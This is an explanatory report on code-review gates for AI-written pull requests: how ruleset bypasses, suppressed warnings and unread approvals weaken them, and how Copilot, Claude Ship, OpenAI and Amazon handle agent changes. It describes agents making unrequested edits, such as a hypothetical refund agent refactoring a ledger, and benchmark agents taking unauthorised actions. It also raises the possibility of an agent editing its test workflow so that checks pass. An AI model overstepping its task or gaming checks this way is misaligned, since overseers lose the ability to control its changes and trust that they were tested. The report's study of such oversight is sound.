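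The team tracks how many human approvals and comments each pull request gets, and how long it waits for a person. It also tracks how often it has to undo a change and how often something breaks. If those rates rose, the team would conclude that it had only moved the work from reviewing code to repairing it. By Anthropic's figures, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share the team had to undo fell by over 40%. The team also relied heavily on AI review and released changes in stages, so the figures don't show the effect of reducing human approvals alone.

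## How and why do people go around these gates?

People mostly get past a gate in ways that its own rules allow. For example, an administrator merges an urgent fix without approval, or a developer adds a comment that silences a warning. Other gates block nothing because somebody set them up wrongly or never switched them on. A reviewer can also satisfy a gate by approving a change without reading it.

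### Exceptions that the rules allow

A GitHub ruleset can list people, teams and apps that may bypass it. According to GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025), users must explicitly choose to use a standard bypass, which leaves prominent entries in the audit record. An exemption, the newer type, skips the rule silently. GitHub intends exemptions for trusted automation, such as a bot that migrates large numbers of repositories. Exemptions would suit a coding agent badly, because the team would have no record of how often the rule would have stopped the agent.

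Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, gives figures for one London start-up where AI agents prepare most of the changes. For about ten weeks, administrators could merge without the approval that the rules required. Excluding a dependency bot's updates, the company made 391 merges in that time, and 264 of them had no prior approval from any account except the author's. The required tests had passed on 379. The company may have skipped approvals much more often than tests because tests take only a few minutes of machine time, while an approval takes a colleague's time.

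The company then applied the approval rule to administrators too, but suspended it for individual merges during a security clean-up. Over five days, 17 changes entered protected branches without prior approval, all but one under a recorded emergency. Thirteen received approval afterwards and four never did. Manji expects an auditor to treat those two groups differently, since an emergency procedure can allow late approval. In the two weeks after the suspensions stopped, all 263 merges into the main branch had an approval and a passing check.

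### Warnings that developers silence

A suppression is a comment or setting that stops an analysis tool from reporting a particular warning. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted 7,357 suppression comments in 46 popular Python projects, about one for every six files. The number in a project generally grew over time.

It is tempting to read each suppression as a false alarm. Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, checked this by examining samples from Java projects that used the FindBugs tool or its successor, SpotBugs:

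| Why the developer silenced the warning | In settings files | In the code |
|---|---|---|
| The tool was simply wrong | 5% | 4% |
| The tool found the pattern, but its assumptions didn't fit the case | 40% | 34% |
| The warning concerned tests, generated files or other code outside the analysis | 28% | 28% |
| The warning was right, but the developer left the problem unfixed | 27% | 34% |

So around three in ten suppressions hid a real problem. All the suppressions would count as effective false positives under Google's definition, but only those in the first three rows are a reason for the tool's makers to change the rule or narrow where it applies.

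Hu and colleagues put false positives much higher, at 34.4%. The gap is partly due to definitions, since the first two rows of the table add up to 45% and 38%. Their overall figures also mix professional Python projects with students' Java and JavaScript projects. In the Python projects alone, 31% of the suppressed warnings were false positives, while developers agreed with 49% but decided not to act on them. Poor configuration accounted for 21.1% overall, but all of those cases came from the students' JavaScript projects.

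Old suppressions can also hide new problems. In ten projects that Hu and colleagues studied closely, 952 of the 1,873 suppressions no longer silenced anything. They also traced 1,537 suppressions through the projects' histories and found 59 that had later hidden at least 184 new warnings, probably unintentionally. One comment that originally covered three warnings later hid 56 more. In 36 of the 59 cases, one person wrote the suppression and another made the edit it later covered.

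A scope check would have the same problem if the shop exempted files from it by path. Suppose a developer decides that the ledger refactor is fine and adds ledger.py to the check's ignore list. The check would then also miss the next unrequested edit to the ledger, which an agent might make while working on a different task.

### Gates that block nothing

A team that tries a rule in log-only mode has to remember to enforce it later. On GitHub, someone must switch the ruleset from "Evaluate" to "Active", as GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization* explains. This step is easy to forget because a rule in Evaluate mode never blocks anyone, so nobody complains about it.

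Xygeni's *Ineffective GitHub ruleset* describes an automated test for rulesets that a team has left on trial in Evaluate mode or disabled, and for active ones that privileged users can always bypass. Xygeni sells security tools, and it doesn't report how often the test finds either fault. Outsiders would struggle to count the first kind, because anyone who can read a repository can view its active rulesets but not those on trial.

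Missing gates are easier to count. OpenSSF Scorecard is a program that rates a repository's security practices from 0 to 10. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Hegewald and Beyer, 2025) used it to rate 3,248 scientific software repositories. For branch protection, 69.6% scored 0 and 0.1% scored 10. Only 15.1% required at least one approval before a merge, and those still exempted administrators. For code review, 62.9% scored 0, which under Scorecard's deductions means people had made at least one recent change without review.

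Most of these projects had no rule to evade, so the results don't show that scientists were evading one. Nearly two thirds of the projects were also archived or inactive. Better-resourced projects do somewhat better. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) compares 5,937 research repositories with those of the Apache Software Foundation, a large open-source organisation, and reports a median overall score of 2.9 for the research repositories and 3.9 for Apache's. Both scores are low, but they cover many practices besides review.

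A team can also believe that a gate is working when it isn't. At Manji's company, a merge tool misread the test results and recorded four changes as passing. Three had failed the required test, and no test run had started on the fourth before it was merged. GitHub would normally have caught the mistake, but the company had suspended enforcement, so the tool was the only check left.

### Approvals given without reading

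Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023), in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, describe senior developers who immediately accept each other's changes to "satisfy the process". Their description is based on what they have seen in their own careers in industry, and they don't estimate how common the practice is.

A milder version is ordinary practice at Google. *Software Engineering at Google* (2017), a paper that predates the company's book of the same title, explains that developers choose their own reviewers and can send a simple change to a less thorough one. That saves time if the change really is simple. But the developer decides whether it is, and the refund agent's developer might honestly think of all five files as "a rounding fix".

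There are few figures on how often reviewers approve changes without reading them. *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022) cites preliminary results from 2021 in which five bad reviewing patterns affected 67% of reviews. That total covers all five patterns, so we can't work out from it how many reviewers approved without reading.

GitHub's records make it hard to tell how often reviewers approve changes without reading them. They show who approved a change, which version they approved and when, but not what they read. The time before an approval is weak evidence, because a careful reviewer may need only a minute for a two-line fix, and an approval that arrives after three days may have taken ten seconds. GitHub also counts an approval regardless of what the reviewer writes alongside it. Manji describes two changes that an engineer approved on condition that someone first corrected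 a figure. GitHub recorded an ordinary approval for each, and both changes were merged without the correction.

### The reasons people give, and some they don't

Many developers value code review but would still allow some changes to skip it. Kudrjavets and Rastogi surveyed 75 developers in 2022, and over 90% considered code review valuable. Yet 56% of those in industry and 41% of those in open source would let engineers commit code without review, depending on the project's needs. For example, when a broken build stops everyone from working, waiting hours for someone to approve the fix delays the whole team. The survey was small and its respondents were volunteers, but it is believable that developers hold both views.

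Developers resent delays even when nothing is urgent. Kudrjavets and Rastogi have often heard developers complain about waiting hours or days for approval of one- or two-line formatting fixes. Companies generally expect reviewers to respond within 24 hours, while some open-source projects ask authors to wait a week before sending a reminder. Waiting is much more annoying when the change is trivial than when it is large, so applying the same gate to both gives people a reason to look for a quicker route.

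Absent owners make the wait longer. The software company SSW advises against naming individuals in CODEOWNERS because the names go out of date as people leave. Some of the owners Lulla and colleagues examined had been inactive for years. If the shop's only platform engineer had left, requiring that person's approval for deploy.yml would push the team towards asking an administrator to bypass the rule, whatever anyone thought of the edit.

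There is less evidence about rules with no stated reason. Hu and colleagues attribute 6.8% of suppressed warnings to messages that misled developers about a real problem, and Google's experience with its text-formatting check was similar. A scope warning that reads only "unexpected file" would probably have the same problem. A warning that includes the reason, such as "The task mentions refunds, and this file controls deployment", gives the developer a specific claim to agree or disagree with.

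### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to allow overrides but record who used them and why. GitHub's *Push rule delegated bypass and custom property regex support are generally available* (2025) describes a process in which a developer requests an exception to a push rule and someone else reviews the request. If the reviewer refuses, the developer has to remove the restricted content before pushing again, according to GitHub. Unlike a path exception, an approved request can apply to a single task, such as repairing the shop's deployment job. However, the reviews add another queue, and if requests wait a day, people will want permanent places on the bypass list.

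Writing down the reason for a suppression takes a developer perhaps half a minute, and leaving it out makes a lot of work later. Hu and colleagues found that many commits contained no explanation for their suppressions, so they had to reconstruct the reasons from the code. They also wrote to 35 developers and received 11 replies. Microsoft (2025) has since improved how its C++ analysis tool tracks suppressions and their justifications, so that teams can audit them. Even when a reason is compulsory, developers can type "needed" every time, and someone has to read the reasons occasionally for them to be useful.

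Waivers should also expire. Developers often don't return to remove them. Of 23 commits that deleted suppressions, nine did so only by accident, as part of a larger change. Hu and colleagues suggest that tools remind developers of old suppressions after a certain time. That would create more interruptions, though a tool could first delete suppressions that no longer silence anything. For a scope check, the natural time for a waiver to expire is the merge, because permission to edit deploy.yml during one task gives no reason to allow the edit in the next.

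Requiring a second approver makes it less likely that one careless approval lets a change through. It also doubles the time the shop spends reviewing workflow edits, from nearly seven hours a month to more than 13. The second reviewer may also read less carefully, knowing that someone else has already looked.

Dismissing approvals after new commits means that reviewers have to approve some changes twice. At Manji's company, this rule cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests (about a quarter). Only 26 of the cancellations followed new commits added on top of the approved version. Another 29 followed updates that only brought the latest main code into the author's branch, and the other 51 followed rewrites of the branch's history. One engineer described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort", but a reviewer who often re-approves without reading may do the same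 when the new commit is a ledger refactor.

Another remedy is to limit who may dismiss a blocking review, which GitHub made generally available in repository rulesets on 7 July 2026. The older branch protection rules have had a similar restriction since 2017 (GitHub, *Restrict review dismissals with protected branches*, 2017), so the newsletter Main Branch is too broad in saying that anyone with write access could dismiss a blocking review until the 2026 release. The new setting matters for teams that have moved to rulesets. With it, an outdated objection can hold up a merge while both the objector and the people who could dismiss it are away, so the list of people allowed to dismiss reviews should have more than one name.

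Some remedies target approvals given without reading the change. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong* (2024) lists proposed tools that would alert people when a reviewer had spent too little time, or would require a minimum number of words or minutes. Reviewers could meet these minimums by typing filler or leaving a browser tab open, and the requirements would most burden careful reviewers of tiny changes. Speeding up reviews seems more promising. Kudrjavets and Rastogi cite a Microsoft bot that reminded people about stalled pull requests and cut resolution time by 60% across 8,500 pull requests.

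### Using overrides to measure a scope check

Recorded overrides have a second use, because they help a team work out how often a rule is right. Suppose the shop's check blocks any workflow edit that isn't in the task record, and over six months it blocks 50 pull requests:

| What happened next | Pull requests | Was the edit out of scope? |
|---|---|---|
| The author removed the edit | 30 | Probably |
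| Override: "the task needed this edit" | 12 | No |
| Override: "the check misread the record" | 3 | No |
| Override: "unrelated, but too urgent to split" | 5 | Yes |

If the reasons given for the overrides are honest, the check correctly blocked 35 of the 50 edits, a precision of 70%. Treating every override as a false alarm would understate this as 60%, because the five urgent edits were out of scope. If the 20 overrides had been silent exemptions, the shop would see only the 30 blocks that ended with the author removing the edit, and the check would appear to be right every time.

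GitHub already keeps part of this record. GitHub's *Managing policies for code governance* describes a page that lists each action as a pass, bypass or fail and lets an administrator filter the list by ruleset, repository, person and date. The shop could get the total of 20 overrides from this page, but it would need the written reasons to divide them into 12, three and five.

The 70% is only an estimate. Some authors may have removed an edit that the task needed because asking for an override would have taken longer, and the table would count those flags as correct. The harder an override is to get, the more accurate the check will look. Other authors may have claimed that the task needed an edit when it didn't. The shop should reread a few pull requests from each row, including the first. Counting overrides also can't show what the check missed. The ledger refactor, for example, would never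 appear in this table because the check covers only workflow files.

The 12 overrides in the second row are the most useful. They suggest that whoever writes the task records keeps leaving out files the work needs, and loosening the check wouldn't fix that.

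## Who reviews the changes that AI agents write?

Often nobody records a review, except perhaps the developer who ran the agent. In popular open-source projects in mid-2025, maintainers reviewed agents' pull requests less often than people's. Amazon now reportedly requires senior engineers to approve some AI-assisted code, while GitHub and Anthropic now sell AI reviewers that can approve changes themselves.

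The open-source figures come from *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026), a preprint that covers 26,999 merged pull requests, all opened in June or July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars. One dataset, AIDev, supplied 21,855 pull requests by agents. The other, MOSAIC-3M, supplied 2,570 by agents and 2,574 by people, so only it allows a comparison between agents and people.

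### Changes that mix application code with deployment files

Soualhi and Suleiman mainly studied pull requests that edit both the application and the files that build or deploy it. A program classified every edited file by its path, and a pull request counted as mixed if it changed at least one file of each kind. The refund change would be mixed because it edits refund.py and deploy.yml. It would be mixed even if the task had called for both edits, so the category doesn't measure out-of-scope work.

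Mixed changes made up only about 4.5% of agents' pull requests in each dataset and 3.3% of people's. More than 70% of the agents' mixed changes edited the automated jobs that build, test and deploy the code, as the refund agent's did.

### What a 63.7% drop in the odds means

The clearest result concerns pull requests of every kind, not only mixed ones. Soualhi and Suleiman took 2,232 merged pull requests by outside contributors, who had no formal role in the repository. Someone other than the author had reviewed 82.7% of the human-written ones and 63.6% of the agent-written ones. In odds, that is:

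- **People:** 0.827 ÷ 0.173 ≈ 4.8
- **Agents:** 0.636 ÷ 0.364 ≈ 1.7

The agents' odds of getting a review were therefore a little over a third of the people's. After adjusting for the size of the change, whether it included tests and how popular the repository was, the researchers estimated that the agents' odds were 63.7% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 71%. The probability of getting a review differed by less than the odds did. It was 19 percentage points lower for agents' pull requests, a drop of a bit under a quarter.

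Looking only at outsiders was sensible because maintainers' own pull requests got fewer reviews. Otherwise, maintainers who used agents to speed up their own work could have produced the gap. But the adjustment didn't account for the individual repository or the type of task. If agents are most popular in projects that review lightly anyway, or if people give them easier work, some of the gap isn't due to who wrote the code. Some of the "human" pull requests also probably contain undisclosed AI-written code, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

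### The two datasets disagree about mixed changes

To test whether deployment files attract extra scrutiny, Soualhi and Suleiman paired mixed changes with changes that edited only application code. The two changes in each pair came from the same agent, used the same type of programming language, were in a similar part of the codebase and edited about the same number of application files. The researchers left out mixed changes that had no suitable match, which were around three in ten in AIDev and a third in MOSAIC-3M.

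| | Reviewed: application only | Reviewed: mixed | No outside response: application only | No outside response: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, MOSAIC-3M (79 pairs) | 72.2% | 73.4% | 21.5% | 19.0% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) | 52.5% | 36.2% | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| Agents, AIDev (687 pairs) | 47.5% | 53.1% | 47.2% | 43.1% |

"No outside response" means that nobody but the author left a review or comment. The two measures don't add up to 100% because some pull requests received comments without a formal review.

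Adding a deployment file made almost no difference to how often people's pull requests were reviewed. For agents' pull requests, it was associated with more review in AIDev and less in MOSAIC-3M. The researchers' test counts only the pairs in which one pull request got a response and the other didn't. Their published odds ratios imply 124 such pairs in AIDev, where the mixed change got no response in 48 and the application-only change got none in 76 (p = 0.015). They imply 27 in MOSAIC-3M, where the mixed change got no response in 19 and the application-only change got none in 8 (p = 0.052). The 56.2% is 45 pull requests out of 80, so it is weak evidence.

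The two datasets also contain different mixes of agents. Claude Code wrote 47% of the agents' mixed changes in MOSAIC-3M but 5% of those in AIDev, which has no file lists for 5,004 of its 5,295 Claude Code pull requests from the period. Soualhi and Suleiman attribute the missing lists to GitHub's limits on how much data it supplies about very large changes. This explanation is slightly odd, because only 11 pull requests by the other five agents lack file lists. The conflicting findings about review may be partly due to differences between the groups of users studied.

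Across all agents' pull requests in AIDev, mixed or not, 79% merged with no outside response. That figure mostly reflects how people used OpenAI's Codex, which accounted for 90% of those merges. These numbers imply that about 92% of Codex's pull requests merged this way, compared with about 35% for the other agents combined.

### An unreviewed change may still have had a reader

A pull request can have no outside response even though somebody read all of it. If the refund agent had opened the pull request under its developer's account, the developer could have checked all five files and merged them, and the study would have recorded no outside response. This could be common, since one developer usually handles an agent's pull request alone. A maintainer may also read an outsider's work and merge it without commenting. Soualhi and Suleiman removed comments by bots, so a thorough review by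 an AI tool counted as no review.

The speed of the merges is still worrying. Half of the mixed changes with no outside response merged within 26 minutes in AIDev and 31 minutes in MOSAIC-3M. When people did respond, the median time to merge was about 50 hours in AIDev and 16 hours in MOSAIC-3M. These times don't show that a review adds two days, because maintainers may choose to review the difficult changes, which would have taken longer anyway.

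The paper also reports that deployment edits delayed merging, but this finding is weaker than it first appears. In AIDev, the median mixed change took 16.6 hours to merge and the median application-only change took 3.5 hours, a gap of 13.1 hours. Yet the median difference within a pair was only 0.84 hours. A minority of very slow merges probably accounts for much of the larger gap. MOSAIC-3M showed no significant delay.

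Another reason to review deployment edits is what the paper calls circular verification, in which a pull request passes because it edited the job that tests it. If the refund agent had changed the test workflow to skip the payment tests, the status check would have passed without testing refunds. The agent edited deploy.yml instead, which runs only after the merge, so the tests are still independent of its change. But they don't test the new deploy.yml, so the first sign of a mistake there would be a failed or faulty deployment.

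All this describes agents and habits from the summer of 2025. Since then, companies have begun to decide explicitly who has to approve an agent's work.

### Amazon's rule depends on who wrote the change

According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* (March 2026), junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now need a senior engineer to sign off on every AI-assisted change. The article relies on internal documents that the Financial Times obtained after a series of outages. One briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes and listed new uses of generative AI among the causes. The Decoder describes the outages only as "allegedly" caused by AI and gives no figures on whether they became less frequent after the rule took effect.

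Under such a rule, if a junior engineer had run the refund agent, a senior engineer would have to approve all five files, including the ledger refactor that path rules tend to miss. If a senior engineer had run it, the same diff would need no extra approval. That is reasonable if the main worry is that inexperienced engineers can't spot an agent's mistakes, but less so if the worry is that the agent does things nobody asked for, because it can do that no matter who runs it.

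The rule also depends on someone knowing that AI was involved. That is easy to tell when an agent opens the pull request from its own account, but an engineer who copies a function out of a chat window leaves no such trace. It is also unclear whether accepting one suggested line makes a change "AI-assisted". Kubernetes has the same difficulty with its requirement to disclose AI use.

Sign-offs also add to senior engineers' workload. Suppose a team has two senior engineers and eight junior engineers, and each junior engineer makes ten AI-assisted changes a week. At 15 minutes a review, split evenly, each senior engineer would spend ten hours a week on sign-offs and would have a strong reason to start skimming.

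### Copilot's approval can count towards a merge

GitHub lets an AI reviewer do some of that work. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The assessment doesn't count towards merging by itself, but if administrators turn approvals on, Copilot can submit an approval that counts towards the repository's required number. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's.

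The feature arrived at the start of September 2026 and is off by default. Administrators can control it for a whole company or one repository, and limit the file paths Copilot may approve. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, suggests starting with documentation and test fixtures (the sample data that tests use) and leaving authentication and payments to people. With those limits, the refund change should still need a person's approval, because it edits payment code.

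File paths are a rough guide to what is safe to delegate. An agent asked to add a refund test could also change the sample data behind an unrelated failing test. Every edit would be in a folder where Copilot may approve changes, but the edit to the sample data would be out of scope and possibly harmful.

It is less clear whether Copilot can stand in for a code owner. GitHub treats the number of approvals and code-owner approval as separate conditions, and its announcement covers only the first. Normally, only an owner named for the file can satisfy the second, which should exclude Copilot unless GitHub makes an exception. The shop could test this with a trial pull request that edits an owned file and that only Copilot approves. Charlie Labs, an AI coding company, recommends that teams on the older branch protection rules list a human team in CODEOWNERS and require its review. Teams could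 combine that with a path limit on Copilot.

According to Smith, GitHub also extended Copilot's reviews in late August to pull requests by bots and by Copilot's own coding agent, and dropped a limit of 300 files and 20,000 lines. A team that turns on approvals should check whether they apply to the agent's pull requests, because if they do, the same product could write a change and supply the only approval.

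GitHub's published accuracy figures are for comments, and approvals are harder to get right. A reviewer that leaves two correct comments and misses a third problem is still useful. But if the author fixes those two problems and the reviewer then approves the change, the third is merged. GitHub estimates that even the most expensive version of Copilot's review misses about a third of issues, so its approval doesn't guarantee that a change is free of problems.

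### OpenAI's reviewer can block a merge

At OpenAI, an AI reviewer checks every engineer's pull request for security problems and can block the merge without a person's involvement, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), which summarises an article from the trade publication The New Stack. The review applies regardless of who wrote the change or which files it edits, so nobody has to decide whether the change was AI-assisted.

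Blocking changes is a safer power than approving them to give an unproven reviewer, as long as the team keeps its human reviewers and can overrule false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly blocks a good change, the change waits until someone corrects the mistake, and everyone involved notices. If it misses a problem, the team still has whatever human review it had before. A mistaken approval lets a bad change in, and nobody notices until later, if at all. Google's stricter limit for checks that stop code from compiling suggests how accurate a blocking reviewer may have to be.

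Four Signals reports that OpenAI describes its review models as "superhuman" on correctness and security benchmarks, but gives no figures for how many merges the reviewer has blocked or how many of those blocks were mistaken. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* gives numbers for a different activity, a security drive in which more than 250 people used its models to find and fix vulnerabilities across the company. Its chart counts serious findings that staff marked as done, with a warning that this isn't independent proof of a working fix.

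The refund change might pass such a review unchanged. A security reviewer has good reason to examine the new library and deploy.yml closely, but it has no grounds to object if both are safe, and a harmless ledger refactor is outside its remit. OpenAI's engineering lead Thibault Sottiaux argues that automated review moves people's attention to earlier discussions of intent and design. A written record of those discussions would be valuable for a scope check, if the team kept one.

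### Claude Ship lets the team write the approval policy

Anthropic's tools went from advising on code changes to approving them within the year. An earlier version of the company's *Code Review* documentation said that findings "don't approve or block your PR". On 23 November 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Ship, which combines Code Review with two new agents, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to help developers ship code faster*. The company's reasons are commercial as well as technical. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* argues that companies lose the gains from AI-written code if their approval gates stay the same.

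Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes how the parts fit together:

1. Code Review examines the pull request, checks its own findings and posts them.
2. PR Steward deals with failed tests, merge conflicts and reviewers' comments by pushing new edits. After each push, it posts a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it. It can't approve or merge anything.
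3. Claude Approvals applies the team's policy, a file in the repository. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes and send others to a person.

A change can go from pull request to merged code without any human action if the team has also switched on GitHub's auto-merge (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes*, 2026).

The policy is in plain English and can use classifiers that the team describes in its own words. The shop could let Claude approve documentation changes, require the platform team's approval for anything under .github/, and require a person's approval whenever an edit seems unrelated to the linked issue. None of the other three designs has an obvious place for that last instruction. Claude might not apply it accurately, so the shop would have to test it.

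Claude Approvals becomes active only when the policy file is on the repository's default branch, normally the main version of the code. If it also reads its rules from that branch, the refund agent couldn't loosen the policy for a pull request by editing the file in that same pull request. As with CODEOWNERS, the file would still need a human owner.

Each time PR Steward pushes a change to address a comment, it risks editing something the task didn't call for, so the diff that reaches Claude Approvals may be wider than the one the developer first opened. The comment that PR Steward posts after each push helps if someone reads it.

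A team can also choose whether a change's author counts as one of the required human approvers, according to *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026). If the author counts, the developer who gave the agent its task could satisfy a policy that requires one human approval.

Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode, in which Claude reports what it would have decided. The shop could use it to compare Claude's decisions with people's. Suppose Claude would have approved 120 pull requests in a month, and reviewers asked for changes on nine of them. Those nine (7.5%) deserve a close reading, since each is either a problem that Claude missed or an objection that didn't matter. The agreement on the other 111 is weaker evidence than it appears, because some reviewers may have approved without reading.

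Anthropic warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. To support the service, the company cites the Claude Code team's rise in merges and fall in reverts, but The Tech Portal points out that nobody has independently checked those figures. The total number of reverts could also have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, there would be 20% more reverts (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Reverts also cover only changes that a team regretted, so harmless out-of-scope edits would not be counted.

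### Authorship or path?

The four companies' designs differ in who decides and in what brings a change to that person or program:

| | Who decides | What triggers the gate | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's sign-off | A senior engineer approves | AI assistance and the author's seniority | None in The Decoder's account |
| Copilot approvals | Copilot approves, where administrators allow it | File paths | Accuracy of comments, not of approvals |
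| OpenAI's security review | An AI reviewer can block | Every pull request | Benchmark claims, with no rate of mistaken blocks |
| Claude Ship | Claude or a person, depending on the policy | Whatever the team's policy names | Merges and reverts on one Anthropic team |

None of these figures measures how many bad changes a gate stopped or let through. A company that uses AI approvals could, with fairly little work, estimate how many got through. A person would review one in ten of the AI-approved changes as if nobody had reviewed them, and count the problems. With 400 AI approvals a month, that would be 40 reviews. If two of the 40 changes contained an out-of-scope edit, the estimated rate would be 5%, although a sample that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

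Soualhi and Suleiman favour using file path to trigger review. They recommend naming code owners for workflow and infrastructure folders, switching off auto-merge for changes to those folders, and requiring approval from at least one person other than the author. Their data suggest that agents' changes get less review because agents wrote them. A path rule that applies to everyone closes that gap for those folders and, unlike a rule based on authorship, doesn't depend on people admitting they used AI. Like any path rule, though, it would probably miss the ledger refactor.

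An authorship rule would require review of the ledger refactor, along with every other change an agent makes. On a team like Anthropic's, where Claude writes most of the code, reviewers would have to check nearly everything, which is the workload these companies are trying to avoid.

Whichever trigger a team chooses, it has to decide whom to treat as the author. If the refund agent has its own account, GitHub will list the agent as the author, and the developer who set the task may be able to approve the result as an independent reviewer. That developer knows the task best, which helps in judging scope. But they also want the refund fix merged, and they may have watched the agent build the ledger refactor and come to see it as part of the task. The shop should ask someone else to review at least the changes to deploy.yml.

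## Can such rules tell whether a change stayed within its task?

A rule about paths or recorded fields can show that a change touched something the task didn't mention, but someone still has to decide whether the task required the edit. The rule's usefulness also depends on how often agents overstep, which nobody has measured directly in everyday work.

### Studies that come near the question

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. They labelled 213 merged pull requests by purpose, such as fixing a bug or adding tests, and found that 85 (39.9%) had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of 221 pull requests made without the agent.

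But the three most common pairings were tests with a feature, a refactor or a bug fix. The refund fix and its test would therefore count as two purposes, although both are in scope. The labels were also based on the pull requests, not on the developers' instructions to the agent, so some of the 85 may contain exactly what someone asked for.

Rejected pull requests might seem a better place to look. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 of them and recorded one main reason for each:

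| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed it | 228 |
| It duplicated another pull request | 142 |
| It failed the build or tests | 99 |
| Maintainers didn't want the feature | 24 |
| The agent didn't follow a reviewer's instructions | 9 |
| Other reasons | 60 |
| No longer accessible | 38 |

The researchers had no category for unrequested edits. They probably counted some as unwanted features, where they also put complaints about excessive changes. A pull request that went beyond its task and also failed its tests could appear under only one reason. The refund change, with a correct fix and passing tests, might well have been merged, which would have kept it out of the sample.

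Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents' pull request descriptions with the diffs in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. Their program flagged a serious mismatch in 406 of 23,247 pull requests (1.7%). On a hand-labelled sample, its precision was 0.742 and its recall 0.548, so it missed nearly half the serious mismatches there. The researchers also classified 432 partial or serious mismatches by hand. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that weren't in the diff, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes.

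The study compares the diff with the agent's own description of it, not with the task, so an unrequested edit that the agent described accurately would count as a match. Still, a change missing from the description may well be an out-of-scope edit that a reviewer would want to know about.

In contrast, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) found in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* that agents' merged pull requests changed fewer files than people's and had descriptions that matched the diffs slightly better. They acknowledge that their size measures don't capture intent. Agents may get smaller tasks, and a change to two files can still exceed a task that required changing only one.

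Benchmarks do compare an agent's actions with its task, but they use situations designed to tempt it to go beyond that task, so they don't show how often agents do so in everyday use. In *SNARE* (2026), agents took unauthorised actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks.

### Undoing each edit and rerunning the tests

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, come closest to a direct measurement. They took 7,660 agent patches that had passed their tasks' tests and did the following:

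1. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines.
2. They undid one block, left the rest in place and reran the task's tests.
3. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

They did the same with the patches that human developers had written for these tasks. The table gives the average share of code blocks in a patch that the tests didn't need:

| Benchmark | Agents | Developers |
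|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 Python tasks) | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| DeepSWE (113 longer tasks in five languages) | 20.3% | 21.5% |

By this measure, agents leave about as much unneeded code as people do, but the result depends on the test. When Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch, agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than developers on SWE-bench Verified. That test favours developers because their own patches are the standard. It is still unclear whether agents overstep more than people do.

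"Unneeded" also differs from "out of scope". Suppose the refund fix included a block for yen, which has no cents, and no test used yen. The tests would pass without the block even if the task required it. Out-of-scope changes can also look needed. If the ledger refactor renamed a function in one block and updated the code that calls it in another, undoing either block alone would break the tests. The path rules missed the refactor, but this method would mark it as unneeded if it were contained in one block.

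The results are another argument against size limits. Agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified typically changed more than twice as many lines as developers' patches, but tests made up 61% of the extra edits and documentation 13%. A size limit would mostly flag work that reviewers may welcome. The unneeded code deserves more attention, because of the blocks that the researchers examined further, 89% changed how the program behaved.

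Anyone designing a gate needs to know what share of pull requests contain an out-of-scope edit. The average share of unneeded blocks per patch doesn't give that number.

### Turning written rules into checks

Many projects have written rules for contributors, which apply to every change, whatever the task. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested how many of these rules a program could check. An AI agent extracted 1,759 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects. The researchers kept the 823 that were mandatory and checkable, and an agent wrote a checker for each. They call the resulting benchmark SWE-CC.

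Each checker selects the work its rule applies to, then tests whether that work follows the rule. For example, Django asks contributors to write commit subjects in the past tense and end them with a period. The checker selects every commit the agent made, checks for the period, and accepts a leading verb if it ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms. Its result for the verb matched a reader's judgment on 3,647 of 3,661 commits. The checkers don't use a language model when they run, so they always give the same result for the same work.

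Two reviewers each examined 150 of the checkers and accepted 87.2% on average, after weighting for the number of rules in each project. Most of the rest applied to more than their rule covered. More than half of all the checkers (529) are approximate, because the documentation leaves part of the rule open to interpretation.

Dang and colleagues then ran four models, each in two agent programs, on 500 tasks. The agents broke 43.1% of the applicable rules when they had to look up the documentation themselves, and about 34% when the researchers supplied the rules in a local file.

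The 43.1% is a weaker measure of the code itself than it seems, because the paper's counts imply that roughly 40% of those breaches involved just 37 rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing which tools were used. Without those rules, the agents' rate would be about 33%. Some of these rules require a person to certify having read the change, which an agent working alone can't honestly do. Still, the result is a problem for any gate that relies on agents to disclose AI use.

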